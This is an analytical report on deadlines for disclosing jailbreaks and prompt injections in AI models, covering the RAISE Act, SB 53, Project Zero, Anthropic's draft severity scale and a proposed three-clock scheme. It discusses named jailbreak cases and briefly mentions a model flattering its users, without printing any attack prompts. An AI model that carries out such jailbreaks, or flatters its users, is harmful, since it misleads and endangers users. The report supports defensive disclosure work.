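AI laws have so far borrowed the duty to report from software security. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days. Neither law sets a deadline for fixing anything. Most jailbreaks won't trigger these reporting deadlines, because California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on serious harm, stolen weights and loss of control, and a researcher who shows that a jailbreak works has usually caused none of these.

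| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Report to the maker | 90 days, falling to 30 by 2028 | Project Zero publishes the details |
| Anthropic, for bugs Claude finds | Report to the maker | 30 or 45 days from 2027 | Anthropic publishes the details |
| CISA's highest class | An exposed machine has an exploited vulnerability that allows automated attacks or total control | 3 days | Agency patches, switches off or disconnects |
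| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer learns of exploitation | 24 and 72 hours | Manufacturer reports |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Developer reports |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Developer reports |

Repairs depend entirely on the developers' own programmes. Anthropic takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform that passes researchers' findings to companies, and said in June that it was creating a team to watch the main channels around the clock. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets deadlines of 30 and 45 days, but they don't apply here because the policy generally doesn't cover what outside researchers report to Anthropic. The company will give other people a month to fix a serious bug, but for its own models it has tied urgency to a severity scale that is still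 a draft.

### How severe is a jailbreak?

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. A rater scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools can do the same | It significantly accelerates experts |
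| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work for? | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work is it to get from the technique to an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

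The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, unless the capability gain is zero. In that case, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Raters may never lower the provisional level, but they may raise it if they think the formula underestimates the danger. They might raise it if the jailbreak produced one especially dangerous result, if it combines with other known jailbreaks into something worse, or if the developer has no near-term way to mitigate it.

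Under the last of these reasons, a fault can count as more severe because it will take a long time to fix. Most systems give more severe faults less time, so the same rule here would set the shortest deadlines for the faults that are hardest to fix quickly. This makes sense only if the urgency applies to containing the fault. Anthropic's one promise about timing fits that reading. For the worst class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations" once it has confirmed the severity. It doesn't promise a finished repair by any date.

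Unlike a CVSS score, a jailbreak's rating on Anthropic's scale depends on what other tools can do at the time. Log4Shell, a fault in a very widely used piece of logging software, became public in December 2021 and got the maximum CVSS score of 10. That score describes the fault itself, and it is still 10 today. Anthropic uses the same fault to illustrate its own scale. Jailbreaking a model into finding Log4Shell just before the fault became known would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. Doing the same today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects the fault and the capability gain is zero.

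A moving baseline is better than a fixed score for deciding whether an attacker gains anything. CISA has moved in a similar direction. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agency's directive as a shift from CVSS scores to real-world risk. But attaching deadlines to the levels would cause trouble because the baseline moves. The following objections are this report's analysis and don't come from a published critique.

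First, a developer could wait for a jailbreak's severity rating to fall. If rival models improve quickly, a jailbreak rated high in March may be rated low by September without being fixed. By then the model does pose less danger relative to the alternatives, but the world is no safer, because attackers can get the same help in more places.

A technique that works on several companies' models is harder to score. If the same wording jailbreaks eight companies' models, each company could argue that attackers can already get the capability from the other seven. The draft mentions widely available models but doesn't specify whether "existing tools" include models that help only after a jailbreak. If they do, the technique could score zero for all eight companies.

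A jailbreak gets zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it secret, and the full score once it is public. A researcher who publishes a jailbreak on a fixed date may therefore raise its severity that day.

The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it has no level for a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons, or for a model that flatters its users without any jailbreak.

### What starts the clock?

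Project Zero's deadline period starts when it sends its report. This starting point is simple because a good report of a software bug includes a demonstration that the maker can run. If the maker replies that it won't fix the bug, Project Zero treats the bug as an ordinary fault and publishes the details.

A company may deny that a reported jailbreak leaves it anything to fix. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that soon after Fable 5's launch, a well-known jailbreaker announced a success and Anthropic answered that it wasn't a real jailbreak. DeepSeek gave a similar answer about the two techniques in the CERT Coordination Center's note. Such a reply may be justified, because the model's answer can look alarming and contain nothing that an attacker could use. Fable 5's classifiers also have a safety margin, so some jailbreaks only get the model to answer requests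 that are probably harmless.

Anthropic's promised deadline for the worst class starts at "confirmation of severity", which Anthropic itself provides, so the company could delay the deadline by confirming slowly. Under ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, the deadline starts when the manufacturer becomes aware that someone is exploiting the vulnerability. That is harder to postpone, but the manufacturer has to notice the exploitation. This is difficult with a chatbot because getting a forbidden answer from it doesn't break a server, and when the weakness is that the model flatters its users, there is no attacker to notice.

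For jailbreaks, a better starting point for the deadline would be a report required to include the exact prompts, the model version and date, the number of attempts and the number of successes. If the developer disputed the report, someone independent could repeat the attempts.

### What stops it?

In November, Project Zero stopped basing the publication date on whether the maker had fixed the bug. That change is a warning for anyone who wants to set deadlines for models. Silvanovich writes that settling whether a bug had been fixed often took several rounds of messages. It was hardest for code that the maker doesn't ship to users and outsiders can't inspect. She expects it to get harder as makers respond to bugs in ways other than patching, such as temporarily disabling part of a program. Project Zero will still track whether bugs are fixed.

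Outsiders can't inspect a hosted language model, and its developer often responds to a jailbreak with something other than a patch to the model. So the problem that made Project Zero give up is normal for jailbreaks. Dave Kuszmar's report of the Inception jailbreak had been marked "resolved", but the same prompts reportedly still worked more than a year later.

A fixed publication date avoids the argument about whether the weakness is gone, but the attack may still work when the researcher publishes it. Project Zero has accepted this risk for software, where nearly all makers have met the deadline, but there is no comparable record for models.

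The alternative is to agree in advance on a test that sets a maximum success rate for the original prompts and for variants the developer has not seen. The rule for incomplete fixes would matter a great deal. When Project Zero first tried a flat 90-day deadline in 2020, a software maker whose fix was incomplete got no new deadline, according to Security Magazine. The team added the details to its existing report, which might already be public. Applying that rule to jailbreaks would mean publishing each new variant as soon as someone found it, possibly for years.

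### Who has to install the fix?

Part of the 90 days, and all of the extra 30, existed because a software patch has to reach users. Willis (2025) of Project Zero argues that a vulnerability is fixed for users only when they download and install the update, not when one company sends a patch to another.

A hosted model has no such delay, which is a good argument for a shorter deadline than software gets. But CISA's kind of deadline would give a federal agency that uses a hosted chatbot little to do, because the agency can't install a fix. It can only stop using the product, or remove the model's access to email and files until the developer has dealt with a prompt injection. That would be like disconnecting a server, and a customer can do it in three days.

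FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, is requiring cloud providers to adopt rules aligned with CISA's by December 7, 2026. Those rules are written for software vulnerabilities. A company hosting a model for the government would have to meet them for the servers the model runs on, but it's much less clear what they would require when a prompt makes the model misbehave.

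Deadlines make no sense at all for weights that people have downloaded, because the developer can't change those copies.

### What does publication do?

A disclosure deadline works through the threat of publication, so it matters how much harm publication does. Project Zero has long argued that it does little harm. A typical report describes one fault, and an attacker usually needs several, plus a lot of skilled work, to break into a real device. Anyone able to do that work could probably have found another way in. AI has weakened this argument for software, because models can now do some of that work.

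A published jailbreak prompt is the complete attack, so attackers don't need time to develop one. Describing only the technique and leaving out the prompt would help, but perhaps not for long. If an AI agent can find a software bug from a rumour, another may be able to reconstruct a jailbreak from a paragraph about how it works.

Deadlines are even harder to apply when the same jailbreak works on several companies' models. A bug in one company's program has one maker who can fix it, and publication puts pressure on that maker. If a jailbreak works on eight companies' models, the researcher has to choose one date for all of them. Suppose each company independently had a 95.5% chance of being ready, the rate for makers under Project Zero's deadlines. The chance that all eight would be ready is 0.955^8, or about 69%. In the other 31% of cases, publication would expose the users of at least one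 company, and might also harm companies that were ready. The 95.5% figure is surely too high for jailbreaks.

In 2017 researchers found Spectre and Meltdown, faults in the design of processors from several companies. Project Zero allowed the companies 216 days, granting one of only ten extensions in about 2,100 cases. They couldn't replace the chips that people already owned, so they changed the software around them, which slowed the computers somewhat. Prompt injection is more like these faults than like Heartbleed, because developers can reduce the harm long before they can remove the cause. Under its new policy for other people's software, Anthropic will also negotiate a timeline if a flaw can't be fixed without changing a shared technical standard.

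### Proposals for disclosing AI flaws

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose institutions to handle some of these difficulties. They note that software security has an established process for reporting vulnerabilities, while reporting in AI is mostly improvised. They use the word "flaw" because many problems with models, such as biased answers, aren't security vulnerabilities. They want developers to document more fully what a model is meant to do, so that a reporter can show that it does something else. An automated process would verify reports, and an independent panel would decide disputes between reporters and developers. The panel would help most with deciding when a deadline starts, since the developer would no longer be the only judge of whether a jailbreak is real.

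Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, put more weight on the fact that flaws transfer between companies' models. They propose:

- standard reports and rules of conduct, so that developers can reproduce and sort what they receive
- disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith
- shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone it may affect.

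The shared infrastructure is the most important of these for deadlines. A researcher who finds a jailbreak in one model has no easy way to learn which others it works on, and if they report it separately to eight companies, the deadlines will start on different days. A coordinator could test the technique on all the models and set one date. But it would also hold a collection of working attacks on every leading model, which would make it an attractive target for attackers.

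Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained in 2026 that researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks, so these proposals have not yet solved that problem.

### Would a deadline help?

The best argument for a deadline is that software companies without one often took more than six months to fix a vulnerability. AI developers are also tempted to delay, since an unpublished jailbreak does them little harm and engineers who work on it aren't working on the next model. In the Inception case, setting a date for somebody to rerun the prompts might have been enough.

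Deadlines also make it possible to compare companies. Project Zero can publish how many days Apple, Samsung and Microsoft took to fix bugs because the clock starts the same way for all of them. Nobody can do this for jailbreaks. FAR.AI's leaderboard compares how hard models are to break at one moment, but not how fast their developers respond. Finally, a deadline means users eventually hear about the weakness. A company whose AI agent reads customers' emails would want to know about an unfixed prompt injection, even if the developer needs another three months to fix it.

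However, a deadline encourages developers to choose whatever fix they can finish in time. The quickest way to pass a test with known prompts is to block those prompts. Software companies also sometimes block a known attack without fixing the underlying bug, but a programmer who wants to fix the cause usually can. Anthropic notes that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

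The other quick solution is to block too much. Anthropic had its main product offline when it trained the classifier against Amazon's technique, and programmers got more false positives as a result. In contrast, Anthropic spent several weeks on its biology classifier, with no outside deadline, and consulted a range of experts. The new version blocked fewer harmless requests. Two cases don't prove that haste caused the difference, particularly since the second project set out to reduce false positives and the first to stop an attack. But they do suggest that careful work on a classifier takes more than three days.

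A single deadline for "the fix" therefore can't be both short enough to contain a working jailbreak, which can spread within hours, and long enough to develop a repair that covers variants without blocking harmless requests.

### Separate clocks

One option is to set a separate deadline for each part of the response. The scheme below is this report's own analysis. It combines practices that already exist in software security or at AI companies, and its time limits are rough guesses.

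| Clock | Starts | Stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | A reproducible report arrives | The reported attack no longer works, by whatever means | 1 to 3 days for severe cases |
| Tested fix | The same report | The success rate on unseen variants and the false positive rate are both below agreed limits | 30 to 45 days |
| Retest | Any change to the model, classifier or system prompt | The new version passes the same test | Before release |

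CISA's directive is a useful precedent for containment, because an agency can meet the deadline without a patch. A developer could similarly contain a model's weakness by lowering a classifier's threshold, sending a whole category of requests to a weaker model, disconnecting a tool or going back to an older checkpoint. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt the same day it concluded that something was wrong, and finished the rollback about two days later. So a few days is a realistic deadline for containing a weakness in a hosted model, though containment doesn't repair it.

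The second deadline is mainly meant to keep containment from becoming permanent. A developer who blocks all questions about viruses has stopped the attack, and only a small minority of customers complain. The limit on false positives would force the developer to replace the broad block with a more precise fix. Thirty to 45 days is about what Anthropic will allow other companies, and it could probably often meet that deadline itself, since it trained and deployed the classifier against Amazon's technique in less than three weeks. Faults that need a new model would take far longer, and the developer would have to keep the containment in place and explain publicly why.

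The third clock counts versions instead of days, so the developer reruns old attacks on each new version. This suits models because any update can undo a fix, and it would have shown whether Inception ever stopped working. It is also the easiest of the three to automate. But testing takes more work over time because the list of old attacks only gets longer, and a developer who releases a minor update every week would have to run the whole list every week or choose a sample.

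If a developer missed one of these deadlines, the coordinator could impose a milder sanction than publishing the attack. It could announce which product has the weakness, what kind of harm it allows, how often the attack succeeds and whether containment is in place. Customers could then protect themselves, and competitors and journalists would put pressure on the developer, but attackers would also learn where to look. Project Zero already does something similar at the start of the process. Within about a week of reporting a bug, it announces that it has done so and names the product.

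The scheme has weaknesses that different dates would not fix. Somebody would have to keep writing variants that the developer hasn't seen. The limits on success rates would be arbitrary at first. None of the deadlines would help with downloaded weights, because a weakness in those has to be fixed before the weights are published.

Anthropic has recently applied a condition of that kind to hosted models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. When a deadline falls after release, users may depend on the product while its developer repairs it, which gives the developer a strong reason to call the repair finished. A pause before release avoids pressure from customers waiting for a broken product to return, though pressure from competitors and investors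 may be just as strong. How much the pause achieves depends on what Anthropic accepts as an improvement. The pause doesn't affect models already in service, and researchers will keep reporting jailbreaks for those.
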